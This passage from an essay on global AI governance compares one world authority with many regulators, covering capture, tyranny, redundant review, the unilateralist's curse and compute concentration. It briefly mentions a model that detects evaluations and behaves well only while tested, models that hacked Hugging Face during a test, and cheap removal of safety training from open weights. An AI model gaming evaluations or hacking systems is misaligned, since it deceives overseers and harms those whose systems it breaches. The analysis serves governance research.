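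*From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) expresses a similar idea with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. Applied to competing groups of workers or companies, the equation implies that average performance rises when the groups that perform better also expand more. For regulators, the equivalent of expansion is other countries adopting their rules, which often happens for reasons unrelated to the rules' quality. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) points out that many countries used the European Union's privacy law as a template while seeking to trade with the Union. The law's spread is therefore weak evidence that it protects privacy well.

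Authorities also need to tell which rules worked best, which is very hard when the harm is rare. If one country's rules leave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe each year and another's leave a 1% chance, the second country has half the risk. But there is about a 74% chance that neither country will have a catastrophe in ten years, in which case their records would look the same.

Experiments are more useful for common and visible harms. Brookings describes a programme in Singapore that matches companies with outside testers who check for specific concerns, such as discrimination in hiring software. So many companies took part that Singapore added an accreditation scheme for the testers. Their interest shows that the programme is practical, but not yet that the software became fairer.

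A single authority could in principle experiment too, by assigning different rules to different regions and comparing the results. This would give cleaner evidence than unplanned differences between countries. In practice, officials who have chosen a rule for the whole world have little reason to fund a trial that might embarrass them, whereas a rival authority would not be reluctant to run one.

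In a 2025 book, Matthijs Maas, who co-wrote the 2020 comparison, also sees room for many institutions to experiment and learn from one another. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, calls this a very "glass-half full" analysis. He complains that the book uses the word "we" more than 400 times without explaining why those with power over AI would do what "we" should do. A few states and companies hold most of that power, and they may have little incentive to use it for a common purpose. This is a serious problem for the argument that many authorities can learn from one another's experiments, because they have to be willing to learn.

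### What do local authorities know?

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places, so no central planner can collect it all. In AI, knowledge of local languages is a good example. A teacher in the Amazon would notice a chatbot's mistakes in the indigenous language Nheengatu long before an inspector in Geneva did. Kerry and colleagues describe a Brazilian project that adapted models to Nheengatu and another indigenous language, Guarani Mbya, with community leaders helping to guide the work.

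Countries also have different priorities. According to Kerry and colleagues, most countries with little AI see failing to deploy it as the existential risk. Oates's case for local choice therefore applies here too, at least where one country's choice does little harm to others.

Local knowledge matters much less for the most dangerous models. Most people who understand a frontier training run work for the company running it, so a regulator in Lagos is no better placed than one in Geneva to find out what the model can do. Many regulators might even do worse than one, since each would need to hire from the same small pool of experts. Cihon and colleagues list this duplication among the disadvantages of fragmentation.

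### Joining part of a treaty

Treaties seldom have both strict rules and many members. The Paris Agreement accepted weaker rules to attract more members. Its negotiators expected the US Senate to reject binding obligations, so they relied mostly on pledges that an American president could accept without Senate approval. The United States joined but later left.

Several smaller agreements may do better than one comprehensive treaty because a state that objects to one part can still accept the others. Cihon and colleagues mention a proposal to regulate autonomous weapons through separate treaties on testing standards, liability and limits on use. They also cite the Asia-Pacific Partnership, an American-led climate group that obtained non-binding commitments from countries the Kyoto Protocol did not bind. Some scholars think the partnership helped by getting around a deadlock at the UN.

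But dividing a treaty can prevent a deal. Suppose the United States would gain 5 from an agreement on inspections and lose 2 from one on sharing technology, while China would lose 2 from the first and gain 5 from the second. If the agreements are separate, China will refuse the first and the United States will refuse the second. If they form a single package, each country gains 3 and both can sign. The ozone treaty combined limits on chemicals with money for poorer members in this way.

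Powerful states may also accept the easy parts of AI governance and leave out the most important ones. The United States and China each supported the other's UN resolution on AI in 2024, but Kerry and colleagues call their direct cooperation tentative and narrow. Partial agreements are worth having if they reduce risks on their own. Sharing incident reports would do so, but a promise to limit training might achieve very little without inspections.

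### Is one authority easier to capture?

Regulators sometimes come to serve the industry they regulate, a problem known as regulatory capture. Cihon and colleagues warn that a central body could be cheaper to capture because lobbyists would have only one institution to influence. They point to the World Health Organization, which faced accusations of undue corporate influence over its response to the 2009 flu pandemic.

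However, the largest companies can afford to lobby every authority. Cihon and colleagues observe that powerful actors are better able than small ones to send representatives to every forum. Leading AI firms joined the OECD's expert group on AI, for instance, but did not seem to give UN meetings the same priority. A small charity would find it easier to follow a single negotiation. If companies accept regulation in theory but oppose specific proposals in practice, as Chesterman says they do, many weak authorities may suit them well.

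How having many authorities affects capture depends on what each of them can do. If every authority must approve a model, a developer seeking a corrupt approval has to win over all of them, but a rival company or government that wants to block the model has to win over only one. The added risk of corrupt refusals is worth accepting for a model that might help someone start a pandemic, but not for software that schedules hospital appointments.

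### Could a world authority become a tyranny?

Some critics of world government worry more about it succeeding than failing, because an authority strong enough to control AI everywhere might also be strong enough to control people everywhere, with no outside power to resist it.

Immanuel Kant gave the classic version of this argument in the *First Supplement* to *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He preferred separate states, despite the risk of war between them, to a single power that absorbed the rest. He thought that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, so a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and eventually collapse into anarchy.

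Kant believed that an ordinary state could gradually reform itself but a world state could not. Fang (2024), in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State*, finds two reasons for the difference. A ruler with foreign rivals needs a strong economy and so must leave people some freedom, but a world ruler has no rivals. World politics would also be so remote from daily life that most people would lose interest in debating it. Other scholars read Kant differently. Pauline Kleingeld thinks he objected only to creating a world state by force, and Arthur Ripstein thinks he was rejecting colonialism. Fang replies that Kant thought most states began in violence, so a violent origin can't be what makes a state despotic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a world republic of free and equal individuals as Kant's ultimate political ideal, so he didn't oppose every form of world government.

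Kant's first argument is that rivalry gives rulers a reason to respect freedom at home. The same rivalry also gives them a reason to race one another to build dangerous technology, including AI. Ending it would reduce the danger of a race but increase the danger that rulers restrict freedom.

More recent critics have added other dangers. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* lists three: less diversity and competition, the end of emigration as an escape from bad government, and global despotism, which it describes as the least likely and the worst. Writing on Econlib in 2008, the economist Bryan Caplan gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would arise within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. He called this a guess, and there is no obvious way to check it. He also warned that people who want a world government to prevent catastrophes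 could be helping to cause a greater one.

AI could make such a government much harder to remove. Dictators have lost power by dying, misjudging their enemies or losing the loyalty of their soldiers. AI systems don't age, and a ruler who relied on them for policing and war would need fewer loyal people. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* argues that advanced AI would also predict events far better, so rulers would be less likely to lose power through a mistake. If defence became permanently stronger than attack, no outsider could overthrow them, and whoever held power at that point might keep it indefinitely.

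Researchers at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, have also asked who should build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. Their answers depend on which options they compare. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project* concludes, with great uncertainty, that merging the Western projects would probably be bad because it would concentrate power. Another Forethought paper, *An international project to develop AGI*, tentatively prefers a joint project by a coalition of democracies, including the United States, to the other feasible options, though it also raises concerns about concentrated power, bureaucracy and poor decisions. A third, *AGI and World Government*, suggests that if such a project turned into a world government, it would be safer with an end date, fixed voting shares for members,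 and major benefits and credible assurances about sovereignty for countries outside it.

These worries apply most strongly to a body that would build and own the world's most capable AI. A body that could only forbid certain training runs would have much less power to abuse, although the right to inspect every large data centre would still give it considerable power. Tyranny is also possible without a world authority, because a company or national government that built vastly superior AI first might use it to rule everyone else. The argument therefore supports dividing control over AI rather than leaving it to whoever gets ahead.

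Creating a world authority could also do harm. Jean-Jacques Rousseau doubted that even a European federation could form without a revolution, and feared that the revolution might do more harm in a moment than the federation would prevent for ages. Trying to force an AI authority on an unwilling nuclear power would carry a similar risk.

### A network of networks

Kerry and colleagues, who work at or with the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies, make the fullest case for distributed AI governance. António Guterres and the leaders of OpenAI had called for a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Kerry and colleagues reply that consolidation is premature and a poor fit for such a varied, fast-changing technology. They propose a "network of networks", in which governments, standards bodies, companies and researchers work through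 many overlapping groups.

Their main example began in 2023, when the G7, under Japan's presidency, started a process that produced principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The OECD then developed a way for companies to report on how they apply the code, and 49 governments outside the G7 joined a group supporting it. No central body directed these steps. This is good evidence that a small group's ideas can spread, but weaker evidence that a network can restrain a developer that doesn't want to comply, because the code is voluntary.

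Kerry and colleagues compare polycentric AI governance to the governance of the internet, which has no central governing body. A nonprofit corporation manages domain names, and other organisations set the technical standards. If one connection fails, data can take another route. They expect several institutions to give AI governance the same resilience, with some efforts succeeding beyond expectations and others failing. They concede that AI raises many more questions of public policy than domain names do, that the internet has spread harmful information, and that engineers had to add much of its security later.

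A deeper problem with the comparison is that internet users generally want their data to arrive, so they have good reason to follow the common standards, while an AI developer may not want a regulator to find a fault. Being able to route around obstacles also helps a communications network but weakens a system of safety checks, because developers could bypass a regulator that has just refused a dangerous project.

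Brookings and its Brussels partner both receive money from Microsoft and Meta, and the Brussels centre also receives money from Google. Kerry and colleagues disclose this and state that donations did not influence their findings. Their argument should be judged on its merits, but it could easily suit companies that prefer light regulation.

LaForge, Slaughter and colleagues, in *Complexity and the Global Governance of AI*, reach a partly similar position from the study of complex systems, in which many interacting parts produce results that nobody planned. They warn that too much centralisation could prevent healthy feedback, meaning responses that counteract a harmful change before it grows, and suggest that a global observatory for AI risks could be a network of regional offices. But they also want governance to have transnational authority that national borders and sovereignty do not impede.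 No network of voluntary bodies has that authority, so their proposal is less decentralised than it first appears.

### How much would redundancy help?

A world authority that wrongly approves a dangerous model exposes the whole world to it. If several authorities check the same model, one may catch what another missed. Kerry and colleagues and *The Digital Gorilla* both count this redundancy among the advantages of having many authorities.

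Suppose three reviewers must all approve a project, and each misses a danger 30% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss the same danger in only 2.7% of cases (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3), compared with 30% for a single reviewer. But requiring three approvals also blocks more safe projects. If each reviewer wrongly blocks 10% of them, all three will approve about 73% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), and the other 27% will be blocked.

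Now suppose that in one case in ten, all three reviewers miss the danger because they share a blind spot. In the other nine, their mistakes are independent, as before. The share of dangers that get through is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.027, or about 12%.

| Arrangement | Dangerous projects that pass | Safe projects that reviewers stop |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 30% | 10% |
| Three independent reviewers | 2.7% | 27% |
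| Three reviewers with a shared blind spot in one case in ten | 12% | 27% |

Three reviewers are still much better than one at stopping dangers, but their shared blind spot makes them more than four times as likely to let a danger through as they would be without it. Even ten reviewers would let at least 10% of dangers through, and they would stop 65% of safe projects.

Whether the extra caution is worthwhile depends on how bad the danger is. If ten of 1,000 projects were dangerous, a single reviewer would approve three of the dangerous ones and block 99 safe ones. Three independent reviewers would approve 0.27 dangerous projects on average and block about 268 safe ones. For each additional dangerous project they stopped, they would block about 62 more safe ones. That would be well justified to prevent an engineered pandemic, but not to prevent a chatbot from giving bad homework advice.

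People often make the same mistakes even when they work separately. John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) had students at two American universities independently write 27 versions of the same program, and tested each version on a million inputs. Different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent, apparently because some inputs were difficult for everyone.

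AI reviewers are likely to have the same problem because they often use the same tests. Participants in the 2026 discussion that Brookings summarised wanted common benchmarks and assessment procedures, so that countries could recognise one another's work. Singapore publishes its testing software for anyone to use. Sharing tests saves a lot of money, but any gaps in a test then affect every authority that uses it. If a model detected a widely used test and behaved well only while taking it, it could wrongly pass review by all those authorities.

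Reviewers also tend to draw on the same published research and incident reports. If nobody has reported a kind of failure, few reviewers will look for it. Most importantly, reviewers depend on evidence from the developer. Participants in the Brookings discussion saw disclosure as the foundation of voluntary frameworks, and mentioned Anthropic's Mythos model as a reminder of how much those frameworks rely on companies continuing to share information. If a developer overlooks or conceals a danger, three authorities that read the same safety report are hardly better than one.

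Making regulators' work compatible conflicts with keeping their judgements independent. For ordinary products, compatibility probably matters more, since duplicate tests are expensive and mistakes are survivable. For the most dangerous models, reviewers should design some of their own tests and have direct access to the models. A single world authority could get some of this independence by running three separate teams, but they would share a director and a budget, and anyone who captured the director might influence all three.

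The calculation assumes that every reviewer must approve a project. If one approval is enough, extra reviewers make things worse, because each one adds another chance that someone will miss the problem and approve a dangerous project. No current law requires a frontier developer to get approval from several countries before training a model.

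## What if one permissive country is enough to cause harm everywhere?

A developer that wants to train a dangerous model needs permission from at most one country, the one where it does the work. If that country's government allows the project, refusals elsewhere may make no difference. This is a more serious problem for polycentric governance than duplicated effort or too many meetings. How serious it is depends on the kind of harm and on how many countries could host the project.

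### Five kinds of public good

Economists traditionally assumed that the supply of a public good was the sum of everyone's contributions. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) described two alternatives. The supply of a weakest-link good equals the smallest contribution, and the supply of a best-shot good equals the largest. If three countries contribute 10, 6 and 1, everyone gets 17 units of an ordinary public good, 1 unit of a weakest-link good or 10 units of a best-shot good.

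Scott Barrett, an economist who studied the ozone treaty, applied these types to relations between countries in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). His 2007 book *Why Cooperate?* added mutual restraint, where countries must refrain from something, and coordination, where they must do the same thing. The last column of the table gives a plausible AI example of each type, though some are open to dispute.

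| Type | What determines the supply | Example | Match in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate effort | The sum, *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ | Cutting greenhouse gases | Collecting incident reports |
| Weakest link | The minimum of *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ | Eradicating smallpox | Preventing a catastrophic release |
| Single best effort | The maximum of *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ | Inventing a polio vaccine | Safety research |
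| Mutual restraint | Whether countries refrain | Not testing nuclear weapons | Slowing down AI development |
| Coordination | Whether countries do the same thing | A common language for pilots | Shared technical standards |

Hirshleifer showed that people undersupply weakest-link goods less than ordinary public goods, and undersupply best-shot goods more. Suppose each farmer on a low island maintains one stretch of the dike. A farmer who neglects his stretch floods his own fields too, so he can't leave the work to his neighbours. But if one large pump could keep the whole island dry, each farmer would be tempted to wait for someone else to buy it. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested this in the laboratory in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* and found the predicted pattern.

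This would be encouraging for AI if every country wanted a high dike. Smallpox came close. Once every other country had eliminated the disease, the last one had a very strong reason to follow, because it could then stop vaccinating. Some poor countries lacked the means, so richer ones helped to pay. According to Barrett's chapter, eradication nearly failed even though it cost about $100 million in outside money and saved the world about $1.35 billion a year.

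Preventing an AI catastrophe may require every country to cooperate, as eradicating smallpox did, but the last holdout may not have the same reason to do so. If every other country had banned a dangerous kind of AI training, the one that still permitted it could have the technology to itself.

### Which kind is AI safety?

In 2016 AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, classed the technical problem of controlling a very powerful AI as a single best effort. If one team solves it and publishes the answer, everyone can use it. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025), by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues from Oxford, the Chinese organisation Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment and elsewhere, similarly classes breakthroughs in safety research as best-shot goods. It classes the development of common testing standards as an aggregate effort. Basic safety capacity and monitoring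 are weakest-link goods in this classification, because unsafe development in any one place could endanger everyone.

They leave out mutual restraint, which a slowdown depends on. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, reports that over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Although the request uses the word "coordination", it is for mutual restraint in Barrett's sense, because each government could gain by continuing while the others slowed down. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville, 2021) draws the same distinction between developing common platforms, where everyone's interests mostly align, and a race, where they don't.

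Mutual restraint is possible without a world government. AI Impacts points to the taboo on nuclear weapons, which no country has used in war since 1945, and suggests that a similar taboo could develop around superintelligence if the governments seeking it understood the danger. But a government could break a taboo on training superintelligence without anyone outside noticing, whereas everyone would know if a country used a nuclear weapon.

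The other classifications are also debatable. Discovering a safety technique takes only one good team, but the technique protects people only where developers adopt it, so protection may still depend on the weakest link. Governments may also refuse to share the technique. Blomquist and colleagues describe a "safety-capability paradox" in which a better understanding of how a model works could help people supervise it but also help them build a more powerful one. If a country keeps such research from its rivals, the research is no longer a public good.

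Blomquist and colleagues also worry that calling AI safety a global public good could weaken the responsibility of the few developers and governments that create most of the risk. That worry seems justified. A country with no frontier developer can do little to prevent a dangerous training run, and when everybody shares responsibility, the leading companies can more easily say that they are doing their part.

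### The chance that somebody permits it

Suppose *N* countries could host a dangerous project, and each independently permits it with probability *p*. The chance that they all refuse is (1 − *p*)ᴺ, so the chance that at least one permits it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

| Countries able to host the project | Chance that at least one permits it, if *p* is 5% | The same chance if *p* is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
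| 2 | 9.8% | 2% |
| 5 | 23% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 40% | 9.6% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% |

Even if each of 20 countries' regulators were right 95% of the time, a dangerous project would still probably find a host. To reduce the risk to what it would be with two such countries, each of the 20 would have to cut its error rate from 5% to about 0.5%. The redundancy calculation for several reviewers gave the opposite result because every reviewer had to approve, whereas here one country's approval is enough.

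Having only two capable countries doesn't keep the risk low for long if developers keep proposing dangerous projects. After ten such projects, the two countries would have made 20 decisions, and the chance that they had wrongly permitted at least one project would again be 64%.

The calculation can also show how much prevention depends on the weakest link. Suppose 19 countries each have a 1% chance of permitting the project and one lax country has a 50% chance. The overall risk is 59%. It would fall only to 50% if the 19 careful countries eliminated their risk, but to 18% if the lax country became as careful as the others. Prevention isn't strictly a weakest-link good, because every country's care affects the risk, but improving the laxest country reduces the risk far more than improving all the others.

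Real decisions aren't independent. If all 20 countries always reached the same decision, the risk would be only 5%, so it helps when regulators share their evidence about a danger. But a developer refused by one country can look for the most lenient government, and a government that wants the investment may lower its standards.

### Why careful governments could still get it wrong

Even a careful, well-meaning country can cause harm everywhere. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, imagine that each of the world's 20 most technologically advanced nations could cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but one estimates that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and goes ahead. Even if all 20 want what is best for the world, the most optimistic one decides for everybody, and it is probably the most optimistic because it has overestimated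 the benefits.

In their model, each decision-maker's estimate of the project's value is the true value plus a random error. If the true value is −1, meaning the project is harmful, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, each decision-maker has a 16% chance of thinking the project beneficial. The chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50% with four decision-makers and about 97% with 20.

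One historical example is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported one or two dozen rabbits to Australia in 1859 for hunting. Many other people could have done the same but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. Decision-makers can pool their information before deciding. If they can't communicate, each can ask what the project is probably worth if all the others have judged it harmful. In one version of the model, a decision-maker in a group of four should then go ahead only if their estimate exceeds 1, while someone deciding alone could act on any positive estimate. The group can also decide by majority vote.

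Obeying national law doesn't solve the problem when the harm crosses borders. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, a later version of the paper, points out that it would only create a new unilateralist situation between nations. This is a basic problem for the case for many authorities, because even a country with excellent laws, independent courts and expert regulators can make a mistake that affects everyone.

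Majority voting requires a decision about who gets to vote. If only countries able to build frontier AI could vote, a country that had chosen not to develop that ability because it considered the technology dangerous would have no vote. If only the United States and China voted, a majority would require both, so each would have a veto. Giving everyone affected a vote would be closer to Pogge's standard, but those two governments would have to accept being outvoted on a matter they consider vital to their security.

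Giving every country a veto creates the reverse problem, because the most pessimistic country can then block a beneficial project. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a treaty that can't take effect until every signatory has ratified it.

Another objection is that people who acted against the majority have sometimes done good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. The later version of the paper acknowledges that much progress came from people who defied their contemporaries, so it isn't clear that discouraging them would have done more good than harm. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply published online, makes this its main argument.

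The objection is good when applied to whistleblowers and dissenting scientists, including employees who reveal a danger at an AI company. It is weaker when applied to governments deciding whether to permit a training run, because money and military rivalry already push them to allow it, and a catastrophic mistake would leave nobody able to learn from it.

### Does a vulnerable world need global enforcement?

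In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compared inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been beneficial or mixed, but one day someone may draw a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. If people could have made a nuclear bomb from some glass, a piece of metal and a battery, he argued, some would have destroyed cities, even if very few people wanted to.

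Bostrom argued that such a technology would be disastrous as long as governments had limited power to prevent crime inside their borders and the world had limited power to solve problems between countries. A vulnerable world might need strong global governance and extremely effective policing, perhaps including constant surveillance of everyone. Bostrom thought it would be unreasonable to be confident that the urn contains no black ball, though he didn't claim to have proved that it contains one.

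If AI became as easy to misuse as his imaginary bomb, it would be very hard to argue against enforcement everywhere. Each country could use its own police force, but every force would have to be effective enough, and no country could opt out. Letting governments freely choose their own rules could not guarantee that.

Unlike making a bomb from household materials, however, training a frontier model requires enormous data centres, so inspectors could watch those instead of everyone. Global surveillance would also bring the danger of tyranny that critics of world government fear. Defences matter too. For example, a vaccine that any country could make quickly would turn some catastrophes into ordinary emergencies.

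Barrett's chapter adds the objection that a world government would favour some groups over others, because people and governments want different things. Nobody can presume, then, that giving up sovereignty would make the world better off, and governments would have to give it up voluntarily. Bostrom's argument therefore gives a reason to want enforcement against the worst dangers, but it doesn't show that a world authority would make the right decisions or that anyone could create one.

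### Do AI companies move to avoid regulation?

Regulatory arbitrage means moving an activity to the jurisdiction with the weakest rules. Blomquist and colleagues mention the danger of "regulatory flight" by AI developers but give no cases. Since 2023, there have been more recorded threats to leave a jurisdiction than actual departures.

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act, then said two days later that it had no plans to leave. In 2024 OpenAI opposed a California safety bill, SB 1047, arguing in part that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave the state. The governor vetoed that bill but signed a milder one the next year, and OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters in San Francisco. Meta did withhold some models from European users in 2024, citing unpredictable regulation,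 but that didn't move any research.

A developer can train a model in one country while its staff and headquarters are in another, and companies have done this to get chips. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on Nvidia chips in a data centre there. American export controls had made such chips hard to obtain in China.

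Companies could also move frontier training to countries with less experienced regulators to get energy and capital, even if they weren't trying to escape safety rules. The Carnegie Endowment reported in June 2026 that power grid limits, slow permits and political opposition were making it harder to build data centres in the United States, while Gulf states were offering energy and capital to attract developers.

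The lack of departures so far is weak evidence that developers would stay under strict rules. Publishing a safety plan is a small burden for a large developer, so it has had no reason to move, but a rule that stopped its most valuable training run would give it one.

A company can also seek more favourable rules without moving, by forum shopping. Developers that ask Congress to override state AI laws are choosing the authority they expect to treat them better, although they may also prefer one set of rules to fifty.

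Governments may relax their rules before any company relocates. Worries about competitiveness helped persuade the European Union to postpone parts of the AI Act. Companies also encourage the sense of a race. In 2026, Anthropic urged American policymakers to tighten chip controls and stop Chinese laboratories from copying American models' abilities, arguing that a large lead would also help efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety. Even if that is true, officials in Beijing can use the same reasoning to justify catching up. Racing looks like a bigger problem than relocation because it can make every capable country more permissive at once.

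### How many countries could host a frontier project?

The main reply is that few countries could cause such harm. A chart by Dror Poleg, with data up to August 2026, shows that the United States and China account for nearly all of the estimated compute used to train frontier models in Epoch AI's database of notable models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

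Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned a share of just over 5% at the same date. The UN panel's figure of about 15% covered only the 500 largest AI supercomputers. On either measure, China is far behind the United States, and every other country has a much smaller share than its economy would suggest.

In November 2026 Cottier and Bye, in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, compared one of China's largest AI data centres, Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, with the world's largest. They counted and measured the rooftop cooling equipment in satellite images to work out how much power the computers inside could use, then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips it had installed.

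Cottier and Bye estimated that the Horinger site in China has the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a common unit for comparing AI hardware, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much capacity, and they expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, although a developer might be able to combine several sites.

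China is unlikely to supply other countries with AI chips soon. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei produces about one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia and is unlikely to catch up by 2030. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei has postponed selling its AI chips abroad. For now, a small country that wanted to become a haven for dangerous training would need American chips, which the US government could refuse to supply.

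The number of fully independent hosts is therefore closer to two than to 20. With two, the risk for one project would be below 10% if both governments examined it and were right 95% of the time. But neither requires developers to obtain approval before training a model. A government that doesn't check training runs permits all the dangerous ones, so its *p* is 100%. The two leading countries are the most worrying permissive ones at present. An agreement is easier to imagine because there are only two of them, but it is still needed.

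China's shortage of chips also hasn't kept its models far behind. Fortune (2026) reports that, according to Stanford University's AI Index, Chinese models have nearly caught up with American ones on Arena, a ranking based on which answers users prefer. In May 2023 the best American model scored over 1,300 points and the best Chinese one under 1,000. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* still finds Chinese models several months or more behind, with American models clearly ahead on reasoning, coding and long tasks. The Brookings assessment is more relevant here because user preferences are a poor measure of dangerous abilities. Even so, a lead of several months would not protect anyone for long if China's government allowed a type of model that the American government had banned.

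### How far can one country's rules reach?

American export controls show how much one government can do beyond its borders. They cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so a Taiwanese manufacturer can't freely sell advanced AI chips to a Chinese customer. Both Epoch AI studies of Huawei cite the controls as an important reason for the company's weakness.

Some chips get past the controls, though. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000, which is more than Cottier and Bye think are operating at Horinger. Renting computers abroad is another way around the rules.

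Although the controls limit how many countries can develop advanced AI now, they might help to raise that number later. SIPOTRA's *Stack battles* (2026) explains that they help to give Huawei a captive market in China, where the government also supports chipmakers with subsidies and cheap energy. If those chipmakers eventually succeed, they could supply developers everywhere without American permission.

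Export controls are also a poor substitute for a safety rule. They are largely meant to preserve an American lead, and they do not limit what American companies may train, so they do not help if the United States is the permissive country.

Europe uses access to its market to regulate foreign developers. The AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model there, even if it trained the model in a lax country. The law professor Anu Bradford calls the wider pattern the "Brussels effect", in which companies often follow European rules everywhere because making one product is cheaper than making two. This could work well for AI, since training a separate frontier model for Europe would be extremely expensive.

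Large markets can extend their rules to products sold worldwide, which covers most uses of AI, but they are much less able to stop a dangerous experiment. A company can keep a product out of Europe, as Meta did, and market access offers little leverage over a military project or a model that a developer uses only internally. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test, before any question of a sale to the customers involved could arise.

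### Cheaper training and models nobody can recall

Compute concentration limits who can build the best model, but weaker models can also be dangerous. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. At that rate, in about two and a half years, a site the size of Horinger could train a model that needs all of Colossus 2 today. Two and a half years after that, less than a tenth of Horinger's compute would be enough.

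There are also more chips every year. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Most of these chips go to the leaders, who will use them to build better models. The most advanced models could therefore stay concentrated among the leaders while more countries become able to build models that count as dangerous today.

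In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for its V3 model at about $5.6 million. That figure excludes earlier research and experiments, so it greatly understates the cost of starting from nothing. But a developer that follows others can avoid some of those costs by using published methods or by distillation, which means training its model on a better model's answers.

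Limits on compute therefore give governments time to agree on a common rule. If only two countries can do a certain type of training today but 20 can in five years, the risk in the table rises from under 10% to 64% unless governments have agreed on a rule by then. Nobody knows whether costs will keep falling at the same rate, and a danger threshold based on a fixed amount of compute would need regular revision.

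Anyone who downloads a model's open weights can use it without training their own. No authority can recall the copies, so a country that allows a release effectively decides for the whole world. A ban elsewhere might stop law-abiding companies from using the model, but it probably wouldn't stop a terrorist group.

Safeguards in the model may not help much either. Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023) removed most of the safety training from one of Meta's open models for less than $200. O'Brien and colleagues (2025) had more success by removing texts about biological threats from a model's training data. The resulting model resisted extensive attempts to teach it the missing knowledge. It could still use such information when someone supplied it in a question, so this method makes misuse harder but doesn't rule it out.

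Governments have been reluctant to restrict the publication of model weights. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have controlled exports of the most advanced models' weights, but it exempted published weights. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May. Governments have good reasons to be reluctant, because open models let poorer countries adapt AI to their own needs, help outside researchers find faults, and reduce dependence on a few companies. For ordinary models, these benefits probably outweigh the risks.

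Publishing a model that could help someone cause a pandemic is probably not worth the risk. If a developer publishes one anyway, authorities can still restrict some of the other things an attacker needs. Companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers, and data centres can refuse to run a model for someone suspicious, but an attacker can go to the least careful supplier. Vaccines and software fixes avoid this problem because one capable country can develop them for everyone, though the danger is greatest before they are ready.

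## Can many authorities act fast enough?

Vaccines and software fixes take time to prepare, and until then authorities have to contain the danger. Whether they can depends on how long governments take to build an institution and how long that institution takes to react in an emergency. An institution that took years to build can still decide quickly. The UN Security Council came out of years of wartime planning, yet on 2 August 1990 it demanded that Iraq withdraw from Kuwait on the day of the invasion. A quick decision doesn't guarantee quick action, however, and Iraq's army stayed until a military coalition drove it out almost seven months later.

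### Building institutions

Trade talks became much slower as more countries joined them. Cihon and colleagues report that in 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. In the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut.

Efforts to regulate autonomous weapons have taken even longer. Chesterman recalls that a UN expert called for a moratorium on the weapons in 2013. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules. According to The Science Diplomat, the drafters have two years, and governments have not decided whether the rules will be legally binding.

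If the size of the tasks AI agents can handle keeps doubling every four to seven months, the rate given by the UN panel, it would grow many times over during most such negotiations.

| Negotiation | Time taken | Doublings of AI task size in the same time |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 trade round | 8 months | 1 to 2 |
| Uruguay Round | 91 months | 13 to 23 |
| Kyoto Protocol, until it took effect | 11 years | 19 to 33 |
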